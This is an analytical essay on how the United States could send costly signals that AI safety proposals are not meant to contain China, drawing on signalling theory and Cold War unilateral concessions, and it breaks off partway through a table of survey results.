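# Costly signals Western governments could send that AI risk proposals are not containment

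## Why Beijing suspects that AI risk proposals are meant to hold China back

The United States and China build the world's most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In recent years, Western governments, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to reduce the dangers of AI, such as cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. These proposals range from shared safety tests to a deliberate slowdown in development, and few can work worldwide if China stays out. But Chinese officials and scholars often see them as containment, a policy of deliberately limiting another country's power or development, in this case China's progress in AI.

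Most of the proposals concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in training them, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba follow close behind. Training them takes a great deal of compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after ones. Governments can restrict these chips through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or giving access to goods, software or technology abroad. They can also ask for evaluations, which are structured tests of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as whether it can break into a computer network unaided. Much of the suspicion arises because a government may restrict chips either out of fear of dangerous models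 or to hold back a rival.

### Chips and the size of the lead

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It acted alone, but its rules also bound foreign firms, which drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their wishes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from 2025, describes the later rounds, which brought new performance thresholds, many more Chinese companies on the restricted list, and then an attempt to control where advanced chips could go worldwide. The Trump administration withdrew that global scheme in May 2025, a month after banning the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier rules. Policy has since shifted back and forth. By November 2026 Chinese firms could buy a better Nvidia chip, the H200, under licence, according to AsiaOne's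 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month the Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese customers who rent computing power in data centres abroad.

Chip policy has affected how Beijing sees AI safety partly because the argument for restricting chips developed among people who worry about AI safety. Their idea, which they called compute governance, was that whoever controls the hardware can control how AI develops. An essay in the Cairo Review traces it through a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, co-written by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. According to the essay, a general worry about misuse by anybody narrowed into a worry about China in 2021 and 2022. The essay's author opposes the controls and gives little attention to the military reasons that American officials offered. But Chinese readers can also see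 the link between AI safety and chip controls in a single submission that Anthropic sent the White House in March 2025, which asked for both strong evaluations of AI models and strict chip controls on countries such as China.

American officials have also been frank about the lead they want. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a Washington speech in September 2022 that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips and had to keep as large a lead as possible. The first big package of export controls came three weeks later.

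Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter controls to preserve the maximum lead over China. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that he also wants a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety, partly to reach agreements that would place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. McGuire would keep the dialogue separate from the controls, but a Chinese negotiator would notice that both slow China down.

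Xi Jinping told Biden in California in November 2023 that suppressing China's technology meant containing its development and depriving the Chinese people of their right to develop. He put it more gently at the White House in September 2026, saying that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other," according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously. But according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, it objects to any measure that could stop it catching up.

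### Safety bodies without China

Western AI safety institutions have mostly developed without Chinese members. In November 2024 a group of governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share research and methods for testing advanced models but left China out, a choice MacCarthy and Schonander regret.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. It set up Project Glasswing so that chosen organisations could use Mythos to harden their systems. By July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. A Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

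That refusal has an obvious security rationale, since a model that finds vulnerabilities for defenders will also find them for attackers. But from Beijing's perspective, an American company had declared that everyone's software was in danger and then kept Chinese institutions out of the work of fixing it. China has not been excluded entirely, since Britain invited it to the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and it took part.

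Even a technically sound proposal can look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back. Chinese developers release most of their leading systems as open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run, test or modify them. Users can then remove the safeguards, a problem nobody has solved. But China has built its strategy for spreading its AI at home and abroad on these releases. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that if Washington used safety talks to press for limits on them, Beijing would see an indirect attempt to restrain its competitiveness. It would also notice that the United States encourages open models at home.

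### The slowdown essay of September 2026

The clearest recent case is an essay Amodei published on 12 September 2026, which argued that the leading AI companies must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. The essay also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. Amodei wrote that these measures, done well, could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a line that Global Times quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

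The two halves of the plan are consistent if one accepts Amodei's premise that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, because a country with a wide lead can slow down without losing it. But a reader in Beijing sees a plan under which the Americans would choose to slow down while the Chinese would be forced to, and the gap between them would grow.

An editorial in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). Two days later, the newspaper covered the opposition of Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who had rejected any moratorium, arguing that America would lose its edge over China. Chinese experts said in the article (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026) that Johnson's camp and Amodei's both aimed to contain China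 and preserve American technological hegemony. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

When the experts quoted in a state newspaper all agree, their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese specialists think in private and better evidence of the interpretation the authorities are content to spread. That interpretation serves the authorities, since China has its own commercial reasons to resist limits. But the newspaper's best material was real, because both American camps had brought China into their arguments.

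### Assurances that did not persuade

American officials have repeatedly denied a policy of containment. In April 2023 Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, said that Washington did not design its national security restrictions to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. That September, Biden said in Hanoi that he did not want to contain China, but five weeks later his administration tightened the chip rules.

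The same sequence has occurred under Trump. On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American aim in trade with China was to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced new chip restrictions. On 20 November, after returning from a summit in Shenzhen, Bessent repeated that the United States only needed to de-risk. In the same interview, he said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

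Such statements fail partly because of their timing, but also because they are easy to make, and an administration set on containment would have made them too. Better timing also would not change how broadly the controls affect Chinese AI. Washington has justified them by pointing to military uses, while The Cairo Review replies that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with few or no links to the armed forces. That reply may be too generous, but the controls affect civilian companies either way, because AI chips are general-purpose goods and no rule can reliably keep them from a country's army while every company in that country buys them freely. Even a control with a narrow and sincere military purpose therefore slows Chinese AI as a whole, and Chinese officials who see that effect have to guess at the motive.

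The suspicion is partly correct. Some American officials wanted to slow Chinese AI and said so. It is still unclear whether a proposal from Washington to reduce AI risk would be part of that policy or separate from it.

### Official contacts on AI

The two governments have talked about AI throughout, with a long gap between the end of 2024 and the spring of 2026.

- Geneva, May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The discussion veered into politics and trade, by MacCarthy and Schonander's account, and produced no agreement.
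- Lima, November 2024. Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a joint declaration without the force of a formal agreement.
- Beijing, May 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but did not yet formalise it.
- New York, 20 September 2026. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, then told reporters that the dialogue existed and that Washington had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gave AI one sentence.
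- Washington, 23–25 September 2026. The two sides agreed on the dialogue, with its next round due in November, and on a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthroughs. Trump said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.
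- Shenzhen, 19 November 2026. By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Trump said that they both thought guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The disputes over chips and export controls stayed open, as Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported.

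These steps are useful, and MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the dialogue should stay limited to exchanging technical practice, without bargaining. But none of the steps required Washington to give up anything it would want in a contest with China, so Beijing can learn little from them about American aims. Some Chinese commentators distrusted even the invitation. Before the Washington summit, Asia Times reported them saying that the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

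### Chinese experts who share the worry

Not everyone in China treats AI risk as an American pretext. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, said in Qi's article that "no single country can handle AI's challenges alone" and called for coordination among the major economies. In the same interview, he blamed American zero-sum thinking for hindering it: "If someone else gets ahead, they think that country will push them down."

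Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, described a possible future in which a few companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. His blog post went viral in September 2026 and is translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). He expects AI to match his own specialist work within a year, and says he keeps working because rivals would build the same systems anyway. His remedy is to give everyone cheap, open access to frontier models, but he wrote, "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that." Liu fears concentrated power more than machines escaping control, so an American plan that leaves the best models with a few American companies looks to him like the danger he described.

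Zhang thinks Chinese observers misjudge how sincere the Americans are, because political analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and polls and look for a coordinated plot, and so miss both the conviction and the infighting. At a conference in Seoul, she told a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years that Amodei supports export controls because he believes democracies should lead in such a powerful technology. The acquaintance could hardly believe there was nothing more to it. But sincerity would not settle the matter, because someone who sincerely believes that a Chinese lead would endanger the world has a reason to hold China back.

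Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks some measures can avoid this problem. He welcomed the American proposal for an alert system because, he told Lim and Kok, it "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust". Each side needs only to admit that it is vulnerable. Bigger measures, such as a limit on training or a restriction on open-weight models, would require China to trust American intentions enough to give up something valuable, and a statement about those intentions has not been enough to earn that trust. An American action might earn it, if it were one that a government bent on containment would refuse to take.

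## What makes a signal of good intent believable

Economists first worked out the logic of such an action for the job market. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant is before hiring, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how a diploma could show which applicants are productive even if students learned nothing useful for work.

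In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education costs the more productive applicants half as much as the others, counting both money and effort. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If that education costs a less productive applicant 1.5, he won't get it, because it would raise his pay by only 1. It costs a more productive applicant 0.75, so he gains by getting it. Any requirement that costs the less productive applicants between 1 and 2 separates the two groups in this way, so the employer is right to treat education as a sign of productivity.

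The sorting works only if a diploma is harder for some people to earn than for others. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from the diploma, however hard the course was.

Political scientists apply the same idea to governments. A costly signal is an act that reveals intentions because a sender with other intentions would lose too much by it. Cheap talk, such as Washington's assurances that it did not want to contain China, proves little because the sender loses nothing by saying it. An honest sender need not lose anything by sending a costly signal either, as Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. The signal's credibility depends on how much a dishonest sender would lose by sending it.

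### A limit on American developers, in numbers

Suppose an American government is one of two kinds. A risk-only government wants to reduce the dangers of AI and has no wish to hold China back. A containing government wants to hold China back, whatever it thinks of the dangers. Beijing cannot tell which kind it is dealing with. Both kinds want Beijing to believe they are risk-only, because China might then join an agreement on AI safety. Suppose winning that trust is worth 10 to either.

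Washington can limit how fast American companies train frontier models. A government concerned only with AI risk puts its net loss at 4, after weighing slower growth and angry companies against the added safety. A government that also wants containment has the same loss and gives up part of the lead it wants, which it values at 8, for a total loss of 12. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their order matters.

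| | Risk-only government | Containing government |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Beijing's trust | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the limit | 4 | 12 |
| Net result of adopting it | +6 | −2 |

The risk-only government adopts the limit. The containing government leaves its developers alone and sticks to cheap talk. Beijing can do the same sums, so if it sees the limit, it can conclude that containment is not the aim. In general, a signal separates the two kinds of sender when:

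cost to the sincere sender < benefit of winning trust < cost to the insincere sender

Here that is 4 < 10 < 12, and both inequalities must hold. If Washington valued Chinese cooperation at only 3, even a risk-only government would do nothing, and Beijing could not tell that inaction from hostility. Yoder's analysis implies that a state has a reason to reassure a rival only when it would lose something from the rival's distrust.

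Beijing's trust could plausibly be worth more to the containing government, say 15, because a rival that has relaxed is easier to outpace. The containing government would then gain 3 by adopting the limit (15 − 12), so it would adopt it. Beijing would see the same act from either kind of government and could no longer learn anything from it. Once Beijing stops treating the limit as proof, a risk-only government would lose 4 by adopting it and gain nothing, and may decide against it.

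A stricter limit could restore the signal. If it were twice as strict and cost each government twice as much, the risk-only government would still gain 2 (10 − 8), while the containing government would lose 9 (15 − 24). But the risk-only government will not go beyond two and a half times the original strictness, where its cost equals its benefit of 10. The containing government's cost at that point is 30, so if it values Beijing's trust at more than 30, it will copy any limit that a risk-only government would accept.

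Beijing has a harder time judging signals than the employers in Spence's job-market model. Those employers hire many people, find out later how good they are, and correct their beliefs. Beijing deals with one American government at a time and has to estimate the 12 and the 15 from outside. A suspicious official can always suppose that a government pursuing containment would gain more from China's trust than it appears to.

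### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied this reasoning to relations between states and distinguished two kinds of cost. Tying hands means making a promise that will be costly to break, for example by making it in public so that voters will punish a retreat. A sunk cost is one the sender bears at once, whatever it does afterwards, such as the expense of mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind, and they do better on average by tying hands, although this makes war more likely.

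Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's distinction involves two separate questions: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterward. The answers can combine in four ways, and Fearon had named only two of them.

Quek called one of the missing combinations instalment costs, which the sender will pay in the future whatever happens. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country to show that it will defend that country, the construction is a sunk cost, and guarding and maintaining the base afterwards is an instalment cost. The other is reducible costs, which the sender pays at once but can partly recover by keeping its word. A government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters spends a great deal, but the shelters will reduce its losses if it does fight, while a government that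 was bluffing has no use for them.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four kinds to AI. The table gives one of its examples for each.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the price depend on later conduct? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a sender that breaks its promise pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
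| Sunk cost | At once | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes: a sender that keeps its promise recovers some of it | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow |

Several of these examples would do little to reassure China. Testing facilities are expensive, but they also help American companies build better models, which a government trying to contain China would want too. The benefits of more interpretable models would offset the cost for whoever built them, including a government that kept putting pressure on China. For a reducible cost to reassure China, the government's ability to recover it has to depend on leaving China alone.

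Most real acts combine several kinds of cost. A law that limited American developers would use up some political capital when Congress passed it and impose further costs every year by slowing progress. It would also tie hands a little if a later president would find repeal embarrassing. Quek recommends analysing these components separately because they affect credibility in different ways. For instance, a future cost reassures a rival only if the rival expects the sender to keep bearing it.

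### Why reassurance is harder than making threats

Fearon and Quek mainly had threats in mind. Reassurance, which means persuading a rival that one does not intend to harm or exploit it, works differently.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. This condition is reasonable because a trustworthy state likes mutual cooperation best, while an untrustworthy one would rather cheat while the other side cooperates. The untrustworthy state therefore has less to gain from mutual cooperation and should be less willing to take a dangerous first step. For Washington, such a step might be to slow its own AI developers without knowing whether China's would follow.

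Such a step must be costly enough to persuade but not too costly to risk. Optimists, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe them, think well-meaning states can always find one. Yoder is more doubtful in a later article. A state that backs a threat by buying weapons ends up better armed, which is useful if it means the threat. But a state that gives up weapons or holds back its AI companies is more exposed to its rival and to everyone else. Honest governments therefore tend to offer small steps, which dishonest governments can copy without giving up much.

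Tying hands is also harder for reassurances than for threats. A leader who backs down from a threat looks weak at home, but voters seldom punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to a rival. An American president who broke a promise to China about AI would probably lose few votes over it. Allies might object, but many of them also distrust China, and some depend too heavily on American protection to do much about it.

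### What very powerful AI changes

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could show that it would not use a lead in AI to threaten another country's survival. They consider an extreme lead, one that would let the United States get its way in every dispute indefinitely. They are not at all sure that such a lead is possible, but a rival might fear it enough to attack first. A threat to a country's survival is worse than containment, but two of the problems they describe also apply to a smaller lead.

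One difficulty is called the power-shift problem. What a government does while other countries can still punish it may reveal little about what it would do once they no longer can. Yoder describes the American version. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with the American-led order, but American observers knew that even a hostile China would have done so while it was weak. If AI makes the United States much stronger, Beijing will have the same trouble interpreting American restraint. The costs that make a signal believable may also shrink. A sum that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer, and a bad reputation matters little to a country that no longer needs anyone's goodwill.

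The type-shift problem concerns the people in charge. Signalling models usually assume that a sender's aims stay the same throughout. In reality officials leave office, and those who stay may change their minds, particularly when dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest show how little drift it takes to spoil a signal. Suppose a preventive war would cost the rival *c*, and an American attempt to exploit the advantage would cost it *V*. If there is a probability *p* that a restrained American government turns aggressive later, the rival will hold back only while:

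*p* ≤ *c* / *V*

If a rival state would lose 10 from war and 100 from American exploitation, it will tolerate up to a one-in-ten risk of exploitation. Above that, it does better to attack, even if it is certain that the present American government is restrained.

Sunk costs work badly as signals here because an aggressive government can imitate them. Suppose that war would also cost the United States 10, and that exploiting its advantage would be worth 20 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to convince the rival and so prevent the war. An aggressive government would accept up to 30, because it would avoid the same war and gain the 20 afterwards. It would therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained government was willing to bear. This reverses Spence's condition, since the government that the rival should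 fear more has the stronger reason to send the signal. Instalment costs have the same problem, because both kinds of government would have to bear them whatever they did later.

This result assumes that the payment costs both governments the same. Spending money does, but a limit on developers also reduces the lead that an aggressive government wants, so it costs that government more. Patell and Guest leave such measures aside because they ask what Washington could do once it had the advantage. Their argument is therefore strongest against gestures that leave the American lead intact. It also applies to some extent to a limit, because an aggressive government may accept even a costly limit for a while and wait if the prize is large enough.

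In their model, tying hands could succeed without revealing the government's intent. If the penalty for breaking the promise were at least 20, even an aggressive government would keep it, so the rival would not need to know which kind it faced. It is hard to find a penalty that large that a vastly stronger country could not escape. They think reducible costs are among the more promising possibilities, because the sender would lose something material by breaking its word, but these would also have to be very large.

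Patell and Guest nonetheless think that partial reassurance may be enough, because a rival will be unsure whether such a large advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would use it. Suppose Beijing gives each of these an even chance. It then sees a 12.5 per cent danger, which is above the 10 per cent it will tolerate.

Now suppose Washington does something that every restrained government would do, but so would half of all aggressive ones. That is a poor signal by Spence's standard. But Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington is aggressive falls from one half to one third, and the overall danger falls to one in twelve, or about 8 per cent. Beijing then no longer has a reason to attack. Washington's restraint would not have to last forever if China expected to catch up.

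Joining a limit on training, however, would require more trust than refraining from war. China would have to give up something valuable and rely on the United States to do the same, so it would first want to be much surer of American aims. A half-convincing signal may be enough for sharing warnings about AI accidents but far too weak to support a binding limit.

### Fear of AI and goodwill towards China are different messages

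When Washington restrains its own companies, it may want to convey that it believes AI is dangerous and that it does not mean to hold China back. Proving the first does not prove the second, because a government can sincerely believe AI is dangerous and still want to contain China. Spence similarly notes in a footnote that the cost of a signal can depend on one ability but not another, so the same qualification may be informative for some jobs and useless for others.

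In the earlier example of the limit on developers, Beijing's trust is worth 10 to either government. The containing government would lose 12 by adopting the limit, 8 of it from the lead it expects to give up. If Washington tightened its chip controls on the same day, enough to stop China from using the pause to catch up, the containing government would keep its lead and lose only 4, the same as a risk-only government. Both would then adopt the limit, so Beijing could no longer use it to tell them apart, even though American companies would slow down exactly as much as before.

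A government that saw no danger in AI would gain no safety in return for the slower growth caused by the limit. If that raised its cost above 10, it would refuse the limit. Beijing could then conclude from Washington's acceptance that Washington was truly afraid of AI, but it would learn nothing about containment. Amodei's slowdown essay similarly combined a slowdown with a call for tighter chip controls.

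Yoder argues that reassurance is generally difficult because a government often cannot tell why a rival acted, and a hostile rival will give harmless reasons for its unfriendly acts. For example, China's claims in the South China Sea might come from nationalism or from a wish to control shipping routes, and the United States cannot easily tell which. China has the same difficulty interpreting American chip controls.

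An act can also fail as a signal because it doesn't show that the government believes AI is dangerous. A government that did not believe in the dangers might sell China advanced chips for the money. Beijing could reasonably infer that this government was not trying very hard to hold it back, but would have no new reason to take American warnings about AI seriously.

### Four tests for a proposed signal

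Four questions help in judging whether an act by the United States or an ally would change minds in Beijing.

- Who pays? A cost reveals the intentions of whoever chooses to bear it. If Anthropic slows down by its own choice, Beijing learns something about Anthropic and little about the White House. CSET warns that companies may count costs differently from governments and may have interests at odds with those of their home country. If Congress imposes the slowdown against the companies' wishes, the politicians who voted for it have paid something themselves. And if an act costs China as much as it costs the United States, a containing government may regard the exchange as a bargain.

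- Would a containing government pay it too? A large sacrifice proves nothing if a government that wanted to hold China back would make the same one. The answer depends partly on what else Washington is doing, because a second policy can refund the cost of the first, as tighter chip controls did in the example above.

- Can China observe it? An employer can ask to see a diploma. Beijing can read an American law, but it cannot easily check how much computing a company has used in its own data centre, or whether a secret project exists elsewhere. Opening such places to inspection may expose commercial and military secrets, so a risk-only government could refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with containment.

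- How easily can Washington reverse it? If the next president can cancel a promise with a signature, the promise says little about the years after the next election, and those are the years that matter most if AI keeps improving quickly. An act of Congress is harder to undo, and nobody can take back knowledge once it has been shared. But a risk-only government will hesitate longest over the steps that it cannot undo, because it may be wrong about China.

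## What earlier unilateral concessions achieved

Governments have sometimes tried to reassure a rival by giving something up first, without waiting for a treaty. The best-documented attempts come from the Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders halted tests or withdrew weapons and hoped the other side would follow. The other side responded quickly to two of these attempts but doubted others for years.

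### Osgood's plan for small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for making unilateral concessions, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. He thought each superpower interpreted whatever the other did as hostile, so one of them would have to begin alone.

Under Osgood's plan, a government would publicly announce a small concession and say when it would happen. It would invite the rival to reciprocate, but would carry out the step on schedule even without a reply, and then announce another. The steps could grow if the rival reciprocated. If the rival took advantage, the government would resist just enough to undo the rival's gain and then resume its concessions. Osgood wanted the rival to be able to check every step, and he ruled out any that would weaken the country's ability to retaliate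 after a nuclear attack.

Osgood relied on a series of concessions rather than any single one. A hostile government might make one small concession for show, but it would have less reason to make a dozen, on time and for nothing in return.

Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested the method with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Thirty-two groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds against a fixed programme that they believed was another person. The GRIT programme stated its general intention, announced each move in advance and retaliated to some extent when a player exploited it. Another programme made deceptive announcements, and another copied the player's last move without announcing anything. GRIT drew the most cooperation from both groups and individuals.

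When Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory of reassurance in a laboratory, players cooperated less than the theory predicted, and their behaviour depended heavily on how much trust they began with. The players had no history with each other, though, and losing a round of a game is a much smaller risk than losing a war. The United States and China would begin with little trust, but Freeman (2025), in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, thinks they could start a series of reassuring steps without weakening their ability to deter each other.

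### Kennedy halts atmospheric tests, 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. He gave up little in the short term, because American scientists had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and could keep testing underground. The political sacrifice was greater, because many generals and senators distrusted any limit on testing.

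The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, praised the speech. Soviet newspapers printed it in full, and Moscow stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. Within eight weeks the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, after the military chiefs had obtained a promise of vigorous underground testing, which partly offset the concession.

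The quick Soviet reply makes Kennedy's speech look more influential than it was. Khrushchev had already agreed to talks in Moscow, which Kennedy announced in the same speech, and the missile crisis had frightened both men. Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests probably helped a willing rival move faster, but it is weak evidence that a similar step could win over an unwilling one.

China, which was about a year away from its first nuclear test, reacted very differently. Its government denounced the treaty as a fraud by which the existing nuclear powers meant to keep their monopoly. Beijing was partly right, because Kennedy hoped the treaty would hinder China's bomb program. He had told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop the program or accept American action against it. The limit on testing that reassured Moscow was therefore also a way to contain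 China. China refused to sign and tested its bomb in October 1964.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced all biological weapons, though no other country had promised anything in return. The United States would destroy its stocks, end the offensive programme it had begun during the Second World War, and confine its research to defence.

Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that biological weapons were cheap enough to give poorer countries a means of mass killing. A president with aggressive aims could have renounced biological weapons for the same reasons, so Nixon's decision to do so revealed little about American intentions.

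The decision helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. Both superpowers joined, but the treaty provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme soon after signing. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. Western governments had little firm proof of this until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

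Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying and had hidden their programme instead of ending it. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found no sign of a weapons programme. American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat, wrote that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false evidence of secret American work on biological weapons.

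Disbelief in American restraint cannot fully explain the Soviet programme. Soviet commanders wanted the weapons, and a treaty without inspections let them build an arsenal while the United States had none. Better evidence might have persuaded Alibek earlier without stopping his superiors.

### Gorbachev's test halt and troop cuts, 1985–1990

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. This was a larger concession than Kennedy's because it included underground tests. The Reagan administration continued testing and dismissed the halt as propaganda, pointing out that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, and in 1986 he let American scientists from a private environmental group install earthquake sensors near the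 main Soviet test site. The United States still did not join, and Soviet testing resumed in February 1987.

Khrushchev had wanted a limit on testing, while the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing so it could develop new weapons and check old ones. The administration would have had those reasons to test even if it had been completely confident that Gorbachev was sincere.

Gorbachev's next big step was harder to dismiss. At the United Nations on 7 December 1988, he announced that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 people within two years. He would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. The Soviet Union would have needed these forces for a surprise attack on Western Europe, and they also helped to keep its allies obedient. The cuts would have seriously hampered a government planning an attack or another intervention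 in an allied country.

The new administration of George H. W. Bush still hesitated. Two days after Bush took office, his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western allies. The doubts had some basis, since the Soviet economy was in trouble and even a hostile leadership might have cut its army to save money and recover. After the cuts, the Soviet Union and its allies would still have more tanks in Europe than NATO.

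Much of the remaining doubt faded in late 1989, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and Soviet troops did not intervene. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting their conventional forces in Europe. Kydd drew on this period for his theory that trustworthy states can reassure each other by taking risks. The period supports his theory, but it also shows how much reassurance can require, since Gorbachev made concessions for more than four years and eventually gave up Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

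### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He invited Gorbachev to respond but did not wait for him. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, added a one-year halt to nuclear tests, and promised further cuts to the army. Together, the two governments took thousands of warheads out of service. By comparison, they had signed their formal treaty on long-range weapons that July, nine years after talks began.

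This was close to what Osgood had recommended, but the weapons had lost most of their purpose. The Soviet-led alliance had dissolved, so American nuclear artillery in Germany would have hit countries that were becoming friends. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made both leaders anxious about who might get hold of Soviet warheads. By then Gorbachev also had good reason to trust Bush. The exchange therefore shows how fast two governments can move once they share a fear, but it is weaker evidence of how a suspicious rival would respond to a concession that gave up little.

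Neither side could inspect what the other had done. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, and Russia still has a large stock of tactical nuclear weapons.

### What experiments add

Historical events rarely differ in only one way. Survey experiments can change one detail at a time, but they ask people about imaginary situations.

Quek tested his four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened war against Country Z over territory. The descriptions varied in the kind and size of X's cost, with size given as 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

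| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

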